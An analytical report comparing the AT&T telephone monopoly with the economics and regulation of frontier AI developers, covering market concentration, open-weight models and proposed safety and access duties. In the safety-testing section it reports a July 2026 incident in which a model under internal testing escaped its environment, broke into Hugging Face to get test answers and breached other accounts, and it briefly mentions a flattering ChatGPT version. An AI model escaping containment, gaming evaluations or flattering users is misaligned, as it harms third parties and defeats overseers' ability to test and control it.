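The case for opening the network is strongest in equipment. The number of firms making it nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, according to David Lawrence, then policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. His *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* connects this growth to the Carterfone decision and credits open connection with the spread of the fax machine, the answering machine and the modem. The timing fits, though the market was only partly open in those years because AT&T still required its protective devices. Bell Labs had built an answering machine in the 1930s, and open connection gave other companies a chance to sell one.

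By separating the Bell companies from Western Electric, the breakup opened the larger market, for the equipment that telephone companies themselves buy. The 1956 patent licences had never done this. The Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

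Competition improved the industry partly by closing factories. Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, found that productivity grew faster after deregulation because unproductive plants shrank or shut down and productive ones expanded. The average plant did not improve any faster.

Watzinger and Schnitzer tested whether the breakup also led to more invention. They used the patent office's narrow technology groups and counted a group as exposed to the breakup if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared the 232 exposed groups with 6,144 others from the same 75 broader subclasses. Within digital transmission, for example, data switching networks counted as exposed because Bell had 22 patents there, while Morse code apparatus, in which Bell had one, served as a comparison.

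Patenting followed nearly the same path in both sets of subclasses from 1970 until 1982. Patenting by American inventors then grew faster in the exposed subclasses. From 1982 to 1990 it was 19 percent higher than expected from the comparison subclasses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. That is an extra 14.2 patents a year in each of the 75 exposed subclasses, or 1,065 a year in total. Nearly two thirds of the increase came from organisations that already had patents, mostly in the same subclass. These organisations had the skills to invent for the telephone network before 1982 but had few buyers for their inventions.

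One comparison group was Morse code, and the estimate would be too high if many of the others were also dying technologies. But the groups also included routing in data networks and network security, which had a great future. The result held up when the economists used the patents of foreign telephone companies instead of Bell's to pick the exposed groups, and the estimate fell only to 16 percent when they excluded software and data patents. A new appeals court for patent cases, created in 1982, may have encouraged companies to patent more of what they invented. But research spending in a sample of telecommunications companies rose in 1983 from about 4 to 6 percent of sales, so they seem to have been doing more research as well.

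The increase was also largest in the technologies closest to telephony, where the free licences of 1956 had the least effect. This supports the view that a lack of customers had held inventors back more than a lack of access to patents.

For Bell itself, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared its successors with a weighted mix of 49 percent IBM, 40 percent Kodak and 11 percent General Electric, which had matched Bell's patent numbers up to 1981. The successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the mix, a shortfall equal to 24 percent of Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year than a similar mix constructed for those patents. The estimated shortfall in total patents may be too large, because the government dropped its separate antitrust case against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T, which may have encouraged IBM to patent more.

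### What the old system did well

By 1980 about 93 percent of American households had a telephone. Faulhaber, no admirer of the monopoly, called its plain rented sets "absolutely bullet proof". When something broke, the customer called one company, which owned the telephone, the wire and the switch. As AT&T had warned, competition divided this responsibility. After 1984 a customer with a dead line might have to work out whether the maker of the telephone, the local company or the long-distance carrier was responsible.

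A single company could also plan the network as a whole, though this helped less in practice than in theory. Crandall notes that AT&T had lagged badly in developing a digital switch for local exchanges, and that the real price of digital switches fell about twice as fast after the breakup as before. Faulhaber, however, saw no great increase in new network services in the first years of competition. He thought that toll-free 800 numbers, which an unnamed AT&T employee had invented under the monopoly, had done more for the economy than all the Labs' hardware of the 1970s.

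Some of the harm fell on workers. Faulhaber thought the old Bell System's staff had shrunk by closer to 35 percent than Crandall's figure of 18 percent, and called the reduction both a human tragedy and a substantial gain in efficiency.

American manufacturers also lost market share to imports. Western Electric's guaranteed sales had kept foreign equipment out, and the settlement removed that barrier without requiring other countries to open their markets in return. The opening statement at a Senate Finance Committee hearing called the restructuring "a trade disaster in the making". The United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988, according to a report to Congress that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote. By 1992 imports had grown sixfold as a share of the American market, to 30.5 percent, according to *Regulation and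 Telecommunications Trade*. Telephone companies and their customers got cheaper equipment, but the change hurt the people who had made equipment in the United States.

Universal service survived better than AT&T's defenders had feared. Local bills rose after the breakup, but the share of households with a telephone did not fall in the following years, and the government introduced discounts for poor households. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to replace the hidden subsidies with explicit ones, funded by contributions from every interstate carrier. Cheap service for rural and poor customers had been one of the main arguments for keeping a single protected company, but a charge on all the competitors could also pay for it.

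## Will frontier AI have one dominant developer, as the telephone did?

AT&T could dominate American telephony for decades because customers wanted to be on the same network as everyone else, and AT&T owned most of the wires. No AI developer holds that position today. Some lawyers and economists expect one or a few to reach it, because they think AI has the cost structure of a natural monopoly.

### One model or two

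The formal test compares total costs. If *C*(*Q*) is what one firm would spend to supply a quantity *Q*, the market is a natural monopoly when

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q₁*) + *C*(*Q₂*)

however two firms divide *Q* between them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, apply this test to general-purpose AI models. Training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Running the model costs a little more with every request.

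Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, and the model is out of date after a year. During that year, customers want 20 billion tasks done, each using $1 of computing. Two developers might each train a model, or a follower might wait six months and then match the leader's model for $1 billion.

| Invented case | Training | Running | Total | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | $1.50 |
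| Two developers, each paying in full | $20 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $2.00 |
| A leader and a cheap follower | $11 billion | $20 billion | $31 billion | $1.55 |

A single developer is cheapest in both comparisons, so this market meets the definition even with the follower in it. But removing the follower would save only $1 billion, or 3 percent of the total, which seems a poor reason to give up competition.

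Two developers with equally good $10 billion models would undercut each other until the price came close to $1 a task, and neither would recover its training costs. One would probably leave the market, and the other could then raise its price.

If a follower takes six months to catch up, the leader has the market to itself until then. If the two then split the market evenly, the follower does 5 billion tasks and must charge $1.20 for each to recover its $1 billion. At that price the leader also recovers $1 billion in the second half of the year, so it must recover the other $9 billion from the first 10 billion tasks, at $1.90 each. If the follower needed only one month to catch up, the leader would have to charge about $6.40 per task during that month, and many customers would wait. Followers protect customers from a lasting monopoly, but if they catch up very quickly, nobody might be willing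 to pay for the leading model.

### The case for concentration

The law professor Tejas Narechania made the basic argument that machine learning can be a natural monopoly in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). Training takes a lot of computing power and each later query takes little, so the average cost of a query falls as a developer gains customers. A newcomer has to spread the same training cost over fewer queries. Narechania conceded that the fixed costs of software were still small compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid.

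That concession is much less convincing now. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. West (2026) told a Senate committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's stock market filing. These sums pay for running models as well as training them, so they overstate the fixed cost, but they still give an idea of what a newcomer would have to raise.

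Narechania's second argument is that the first developer in a market sees what customers ask for before its competitors do, and can train its model on those requests. The better model attracts more customers, who supply more data. If this loop is strong enough, a small early lead becomes permanent, much as Bell's larger network in Buffalo kept drawing subscribers away from its rival.

A third argument concerns suppliers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate important parts of chip production, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud. The cloud companies also have interests in the models. Google builds its own, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according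 to Tech Policy Press. An independent newcomer may therefore have to rent its computers from a company that profits when a rival does well. Western Electric's competitors had a similar problem when their only large customers were Bell companies.

Narechania and Sitaraman think open-source models are an imperfect substitute for other competition, given how the industry is organised. They also warn that waiting would give the leading companies time to entrench themselves. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra raised similar concerns about concentration.

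The supplier argument is the hardest of the three to dismiss, but it supports a forecast of a few large groups of companies rather than one dominant company like AT&T. Only the arguments about training costs and user data could support a forecast of a single dominant developer.

### Do followers keep the market open?

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, answer the argument about training costs in two ways. They first compare the cost with the size of the market. By their rough figures, OpenAI could spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running costs and bring in more than $10 billion a year. A market that size has room for several companies that each pay for training.

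Goldstein and Salib also argue that catching up is cheap, citing an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model much better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure left out research too, and that others can now reuse what DeepSeek learned.

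The eight-month estimate alone can't account for the follower in the example above. At that rate, matching a $10 billion model would still cost about $5.9 billion after six months, and the cost would take about 27 months to fall to $1 billion. Followers have another advantage, according to Goldstein and Salib, because each further improvement in performance takes a much larger increase in computing power than the last. If a model's error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power has an error only about 12 percent higher. The follower's model is still worse, but many customers may not notice or care.

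They answer the data argument by pointing to a change in training methods. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Engineers have to build good problems and virtual environments, but they don't need millions of users. Training too closely on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering.

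This weakens the data argument but does not refute it. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again if models learn from practical work, such as by directing a person's hands to learn an electrician's job. Models may already be able to learn in a similar way from software work. When a company's engineers use an AI agent to fix a program, the agent's attempts and the test results together closely resemble a reinforcement learning exercise. The developer with the most customers could collect the most data of this kind, if the customers allowed it.

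Goldstein and Salib's final argument is that some market power is useful. Patents give inventors a temporary monopoly to make inventing profitable, and the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that innovation can be greatest when companies face competition but can still profit from getting ahead. The leader in the example needs its six months of charging $1.90 a task for the same reason. Goldstein and Salib think that about four companies at the frontier, with cheaper followers close behind, may be near the best arrangement. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they would let the companies keep competing, because nobody knows which lines of research will succeed.

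Their reasoning supports expecting a temporary lead that the leader has to keep earning, but not the lasting protection that AT&T had. It also doesn't affect much of the supplier argument, since they deliberately exclude chips and cloud computing and agree that those markets look more concentrated.

They are also closer to Narechania on costs than their title suggests. They admit that a second railway is wasteful even if the cost of laying track halves every eight months, but they argue that the waste soon becomes too small to matter. That seems right on the cost figures they give.

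### The market in late 2026

Which developer leads depends on what we measure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic, which started 2025 at $1 billion, had reportedly overtaken OpenAI with $65 billion.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, among American businesses that are customers of the finance company Ramp, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI in October 2026. But *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports that OpenAI came first among the platforms 162 companies mainly used to build AI agents, with 33 percent. Google came second with 24 percent, and Anthropic had 11 percent.

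Other companies are still entering the market. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses as customers in October, up from 4.1 percent a month before. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta released its first frontier model the same month. According to Kharazian, the average price of a given amount of AI text fell by 21 percent in a month. This does not look like a market with one dominant company, although a handful of companies hold most of it.

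Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, add a different kind of competition. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each one lags behind the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had released a model with that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

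The lag changes as new models come out. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, so these releases give no clear sign that followers are catching up or falling further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives similar figures of about four months. Closed models still do better at some valuable work, such as expert knowledge tasks and finding several facts in a very long document.

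A few months is little time to charge monopoly prices. Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because a customer who can get nearly the same thing for less won't pay much extra. This was less true in 2025, when few people used open models for paid work. By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

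However, the public lag is only a lower limit. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If Anthropic had used its model internally for four months before releasing it, Kimi would be about seven months behind. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, but its maker can use it for research.

The argument from fast followers could fail if AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and its AI doubles the speed of its research. If the follower's speed stays the same, after a year the leader is ahead by fifteen months of ordinary progress. If the follower reaches the same point three months later and then speeds up too, the lead grows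 to six months of ordinary progress, but the follower can still cover that in three months.

Whether self-accelerating research produces a single dominant developer depends largely on whether followers soon get the same help from their own AI. Capable open-weight models suggest that they might. But the leaders have far more computing power, so followers might not be able to use that help on the same scale. The estimate that training costs halve every eight months dates from 2024, so it can't settle this. Self-accelerating research seems the most plausible route to a single dominant developer, and it is also the route for which the telephone's history is least useful as a guide.

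### Why callers needed one network

A telephone's value depended on who else was on the network, but an AI model can write the same program for a customer whether it has a thousand other users or a billion. A larger user base may help users indirectly, through better training data or cheaper service, but a company that chooses a small developer can still communicate with people who use a larger one.

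This makes it easy to use several models at once. In the Ramp figures, 56.8 percent of businesses paid for AI from any provider. The shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. In Mozilla's survey, half of the developers used both open and closed models.

Some businesses once had to pay for two telephones because each reached different people. A business with two AI subscriptions usually has both because each is better at something or because it wants to compare them, and it could cancel one and still do most of its work.

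Customers do switch between developers. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Google's models took in more money than Anthropic's for the first time that year on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one connection. People who use such a service are the most likely to switch, so this is weak evidence about other customers. Switching is harder for a company that has built its agents around one developer's tools. Marshall found that 69 percent of the companies with OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one. Such lock-in can keep a developer's existing customers, but it doesn't stop new customers from choosing another developer.

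AT&T also owned the only telephone line into most buildings. AI developers reach their customers over the internet, which none of them controls. The closest equivalent to that line may be the supply of chips and cloud computing, which model developers themselves buy.

Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, argues in *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (Brookings, 2026) that AI and telephony should be treated differently. Each network creates "its own economic logic", he writes, and policymakers go wrong when they expect the next one to behave like the last. Telephony was thought to need a single set of wires in each area, though historians dispute this, and regulators demanded open access in return for allowing a monopoly. The internet used those wires, but its most profitable monopolies arose in search, social media and advertising. AI differs again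 because it produces decisions and actions rather than just carrying messages.

Wheeler thinks a few companies are gaining control of the chips, cloud services, models and sales channels that everyone else needs, and he wants rules before that control becomes entrenched. He agrees with Goldstein and Salib that the telephone is a poor guide to AI's economics, but they disagree about how much danger remains. Both views could be right, because Wheeler is looking at the whole supply chain while Goldstein and Salib are looking at the market for models.

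### After a crash

Wheeler also argues, in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), that a financial bust like those of the railways could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A market with several developers today could lose some of them without any change in the technology.

Several infrastructure industries have consolidated after a bust. Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that seven financial groups came to control two thirds of American railway mileage after the Panic of 1873 and the reorganisations that followed. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, and regional monopolies emerged from the restructuring. After the telecommunications bust of 2000 to 2003, Verizon absorbed MCI, the company that had once broken into AT&T's long-distance business.

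In those busts, newcomers could use what the failed companies had built. Railway track lasted for decades, and carriers still use fibre laid in the 1990s. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips stay competitive for one to three years, so a bankrupt data centre would be of little use to a new developer. He expects the survivors to be Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, because they can keep buying new chips with profits from their other businesses.

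Anthropic and OpenAI have no such businesses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed commitments with customers who can leave at any time. Easy switching protects customers from a monopoly, but it also makes the developer's income less secure. Kharazian adds that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that many of these businesses are venture-backed technology companies, which would suffer in the same crash.

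As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments falls due evenly over eight years, at $100 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its annualized revenue in November 2026 at $81 billion. If a crash cut that revenue to $40 billion, the company would be $60 billion a year short on computing alone, and its cash would last a little over two years. Its actual contracts may be more flexible, and it had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. But a developer with such a shortfall would need a rescuer, most obviously the cloud companies that supply and partly own it.

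A crash would probably leave fewer independent developers, with larger owners. Kshirsagar lists four survivors, and the railway and telecommunications busts each left several companies too. Open-weight models would also survive, since nobody can repossess a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They could help new companies start, as old track and fibre once did, although someone would still have to pay to train their successors. A crash could bring AI closer to a monopoly, but reaching one would probably take another round of mergers, with official approval.

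### Choosing the monopolist

A government that offered the AT&T bargain to one AI developer now would have to make that developer dominant before regulating it. AT&T was already far ahead when it received most of its protection, and many city customers had asked for a single network. No comparable group of customers is asking for a single AI developer.

Officials would first have to pick a company. The one with the highest revenue was OpenAI in the summer of 2025 and Anthropic a year later. Officials would then have to shut the other companies out or merge them into the winner, even though at least half of the businesses that pay for AI on Ramp bought from both OpenAI and Anthropic. They would also have to keep American customers from using open-weight models, including Chinese models whose training the United States cannot prevent.

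Less direct policies could have the same effect. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics fear a slowdown in development would strengthen the leading companies just as others were trying to catch up.

The protected developer could then raise its prices or let its service decline without losing customers to a follower. Regulators would need utility-style rules on price and access to replace the competition they had removed. The strict cost test does little to justify this arrangement. In the invented example, protection from the follower saves $1 billion on a total of $31 billion, and a price increase of only 5 cents a task would offset the entire saving.

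## What would each term of the bargain become for an AI developer?

Nobody appears to have proposed the whole AT&T package for an AI company. Proposals that borrow from utility law usually impose a utility's duties without granting a protected market, and proposals that protect developers usually protect all of them. Assembling the whole package means combining several people's ideas and filling the gaps from telephone practice.

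The idea of treating AI as a utility is popular. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" (Sitaraman, *AI as a Public Utility*, 2026). Matt Huber and Holly Buck argue for the idea from the political left in Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025). They would require large AI systems to provide "reasonable rates and access".

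Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, warns that utility law has taken many forms. American lawmakers have applied it to railways, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths. Most of these businesses sold a service that many other activities depended on, and their competition was weakened by factors such as a natural monopoly or a high cost of switching supplier. AI models clearly meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second is disputed, so Sitaraman asks separately which layers of the industry need regulation and which tools suit each one.

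*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes an arrangement that partly resembles the AT&T bargain. A company develops artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the mental work that people do) and sells shares to investors around the world, but remains subject to the ordinary law of its home country. If the company were American, the US government could stop it from releasing unsafe products, or halt its work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards.

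In the table, "reconstruction" marks a term that extends telephone practice to AI and that nobody seems to have proposed in that form.

| Term | What AT&T had or owed | Version for an AI developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | Certificates that kept out competing lines | A ban on frontier training by anyone else | Reconstruction |
| Antitrust exemption | Permission to buy competitors | Permission to cooperate on safety, or to merge | Anthropic has asked for guidance on cooperation; the merger version is a reconstruction |
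| Liability shield | No liability for callers' crimes | No liability for customers' misuse | Proposed for any certified developer |
| Guaranteed purchases | Bell companies' orders from Western Electric | Long government contracts | Reconstruction |
| Safety | No close equivalent | Testing, power to block a release, incident reports, research spending | Mostly proposed; the spending rule is a reconstruction |
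| Access | Service to all on equal terms | The same for businesses that build on the model | Proposed for all developers |
| Price | Costs plus a return on capital | The same, with computers as the main capital | Proposed in general; the formula is a reconstruction |
| Licensing | Patents and manufacturing drawings | Safety methods, and perhaps model weights | Reconstruction |
| Business lines | Regulated communications only | Limits on selling applications | Proposed |

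### What a government could offer

An exclusive licence would be the closest match to AT&T's position. The 1934 law stopped anyone from building a competing interstate line without a certificate, and an AI version would stop other companies from training frontier models. The AI law would have to define "frontier model", which is harder than defining a telephone line.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have applied safety rules to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, models that did better by working longer on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. An exclusive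 licence based on the same kind of limit would be weakened in the same way, because a company without the licence could stay below the limit and still compete for the licence holder's customers.

An antitrust exemption like the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which let telephone companies merge, would let the leading AI developer buy its rivals. Developers have asked for something much narrower. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes their fear that working together on safety will attract antitrust investigations, and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what developers may do. An exemption would have to name the conduct it covers, because companies could share a test for dangerous behaviour and still compete for customers, but agreeing on prices or release dates would remove some of that competition.

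*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the most detailed exchange of protection for duties. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year and certify it if it met the standards. Nobody could then sue the certified developer for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

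The shield would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a test and defrauds people online. Ball also tries to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. If the commission found that a certifier had neglected its work, it could cancel the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier had certified would lose its shield. A careful company that joined a lax certifier could therefore lose its protection because of another company's accident.

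Ball justifies the shield by comparing AI with older infrastructure. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the telephone company. An electricity company may be liable for a fire started by a badly maintained line, but not for what a criminal does with its electricity. Ball thinks intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so a developer liable for all of them would be liable for almost anything.

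The comparison is weak in one respect because, as Lawrence notes, telephone networks passively carry what their users say, while an AI model produces the content itself. A telephone company can't usually prevent a fraud without listening to everyone's calls, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse a request and can watch for suspicious patterns of use. A court could therefore reasonably ask whether the developer took these steps.

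Ball allows for a smaller shield, covering harm only up to a limit such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise, or the protection could end altogether. This version seems to fit AI better, although it would still leave some victims with nobody to sue except the person who misused the model. Ball reports that only about half the money awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal vaccine injury programme. But that programme replaced lawsuits with a compensation scheme, which Ball's plan lacks.

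Guaranteed purchases would also avoid a legal monopoly. Western Electric could count on orders from the Bell companies, and a government could similarly promise to buy a set amount of AI service for ten years. The developer could borrow against that income, and the contract could include safety duties. A large enough contract could still damage competition. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the research centre's work, warns that federal contracts can entrench dominant AI companies.

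Officials can offer the liability shield and the purchase contract to several developers at once, a practical advantage over the exclusive licence. The shield protects a company from lawsuits, and the contract protects it from a fall in demand.

### Safety duties the telephone never had

Telephone regulators dealt with price, service, market entry and faulty equipment, and had no reason to consider whether a new switch might help someone make a weapon.

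Lawrence finds a partial precedent in wiretapping. Congress requires telecommunications companies to help with lawful wiretaps and hand over certain records. The three big American mobile operators together receive thousands of such requests a day, and smaller operators must comply too. Lawrence concludes that a market with several competitors can support strong security duties if the companies and the government pay for the staff and technology. If that holds for AI, officials would not need to create a monopoly to have a company they could regulate. The precedent is limited because an operator knows how its network will respond to a wiretap order, while AI researchers, as Ball notes, do not fully understand how their systems work or how to control them.

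The most familiar proposal is testing before release. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, asked a Senate subcommittee to make government testing mandatory for cyberattack risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers would have to reduce the risks the testers found. The same tests would apply to open-weight models, but Ramzanali opposes any rule that would effectively ban them. Doing both would take some care, because once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't add monitoring or withdraw it, as the developer of a closed model can.

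Anthropic has proposed a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft, and OpenAI published its own framework eight days earlier. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's framework, finds that the company specified preemption, which normally means federal law overriding state law, in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. The 1913 Kingsbury letter had a similar imbalance. A government that accepted such an offer should settle the tests before giving the company anything in return.

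Testing has little force unless someone can block a release. The American government has already tried an informal version of this power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model, apparently because officials feared its hacking ability would reach the wrong people. A private request can work quickly, but it gives the company no published standard to meet and no way to appeal. A formal power might give the testers sixty days, require them to name the dangerous ability they found, and let the developer fix the problem and reapply. The deadline would be essential, because the FCC took seven years to rule on a plastic cup for telephones, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then.

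A test before release can also come too late. In July 2026, as Ramzanali recounts, OpenAI was testing a model internally with its safeguards deliberately reduced. The model got around the limits of its test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had also breached at least four other outside accounts. Customers could not yet use this version, so a duty that began at release would not have applied.

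Ball and Ramakrishnan would deal with such cases by regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The company would have duties covering all its risky activities, including how it tests models, uses them internally, guards its research secrets and checks its staff. They compare this to regulating banks rather than drugs. Regulators can approve each drug because it stays much the same once it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

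Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so under a model-based rule, lawyers would have to decide which changes required a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk. A duty to report incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in within a few days would fit easily into the same system.

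They leave open how strict the duties should be. At the lenient end, a company would only have to disclose its riskiest activities. It might also have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but American courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and only a handful of companies could try it. A harder problem would arise if dangerous abilities spread to developers well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. The problem would be especially serious in an AT&T-style bargain, because a promise from one leading company would not bind the smaller ones.

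Requiring an AI developer to spend a share of its revenue on safety research would copy the way the telephone system funded Bell Labs. The Bell System spent about 0.3 percent of its revenue on research in the mid-1960s. At that rate, a developer with $65 billion in revenue would spend $195 million on safety. At the rate of the licence fee that local telephone companies paid, about 1 percent, it would spend $650 million.

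Regulators would then have to decide what counts as safety research. Research that makes a model reliably follow instructions reduces some dangers, but it also makes the product easier to sell, so the developer would probably have paid for it anyway. A company could meet the whole quota by relabelling such work. Auditors could exclude projects that mainly improve the product, but they would need access to the company's research plans and would often disagree with the company about which projects to exclude.

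### Equal access and dangerous users

The duty to treat customers equally is older than the telephone. In its 1846 bylaws, drawn up in Maryland, Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised that the first to come would be "first served, without regard to sex, wealth, or station", with exceptions such as government messages in an emergency. Connecticut extended its telegraph law in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone". Ramzanali told the senators this history to support a similar duty for AI developers, which would forbid them from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similarly placed customers.

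The main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose software agent writes and reviews code. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the case in detail. By April 2025, Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million, and its default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under five days' notice that it would lose direct access to several Claude models. Some frustrated users left for competing products.

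Anthropic said it was giving its limited capacity to lasting partners. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, added that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic also sold its own coding agent, Claude Code, so it was cutting off a competitor as well as a possible subsidiary of its main rival. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest.

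The Windsurf case shows that a developer can hurt a customer quickly, but it is weaker evidence that every developer needs a duty to serve. Companies in competitive markets often refuse to supply a rival. Windsurf could offer other companies' models, and it now offers more than twenty. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that leadership in AI may work like a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months after a major release. A start-up whose competitors have the best model may not survive until a better one is released. This argument is plausible for coding tools, where users notice small differences in quality. It would be far stronger if a government had given one developer an exclusive licence, because a start-up that lost access would have no other supplier.

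The sample law takes its main rule from the Communications Act of 1934. It bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges, speed, usage limits and access to new versions. The developer's own applications and those it has invested in count as customers. The developer could not charge a customer for switching to another model, or use confidential information from a customer's application to build a competing one. It would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service. It could sell faster service at a higher price if it offered the same terms to similar customers.

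These rules would matter most when computing capacity is scarce. If demand exceeded capacity by a quarter, a developer bound by equal treatment would have to cut everyone's service by a fifth, including that of its own coding agent. Without that rule, it could keep its own agent at full speed and cut outside customers' service by much more. The Federal Trade Commission found a similar case in which a cloud company gave a large AI developer it had partnered with priority over a start-up for access to leading chips.

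A telephone company could treat everyone equally by ignoring what they said, but an AI developer can't do the same if it also has a duty to prevent misuse. It has to decide whom to trust, and if it can refuse dangerous customers, it could also refuse competitors by claiming they are dangerous.

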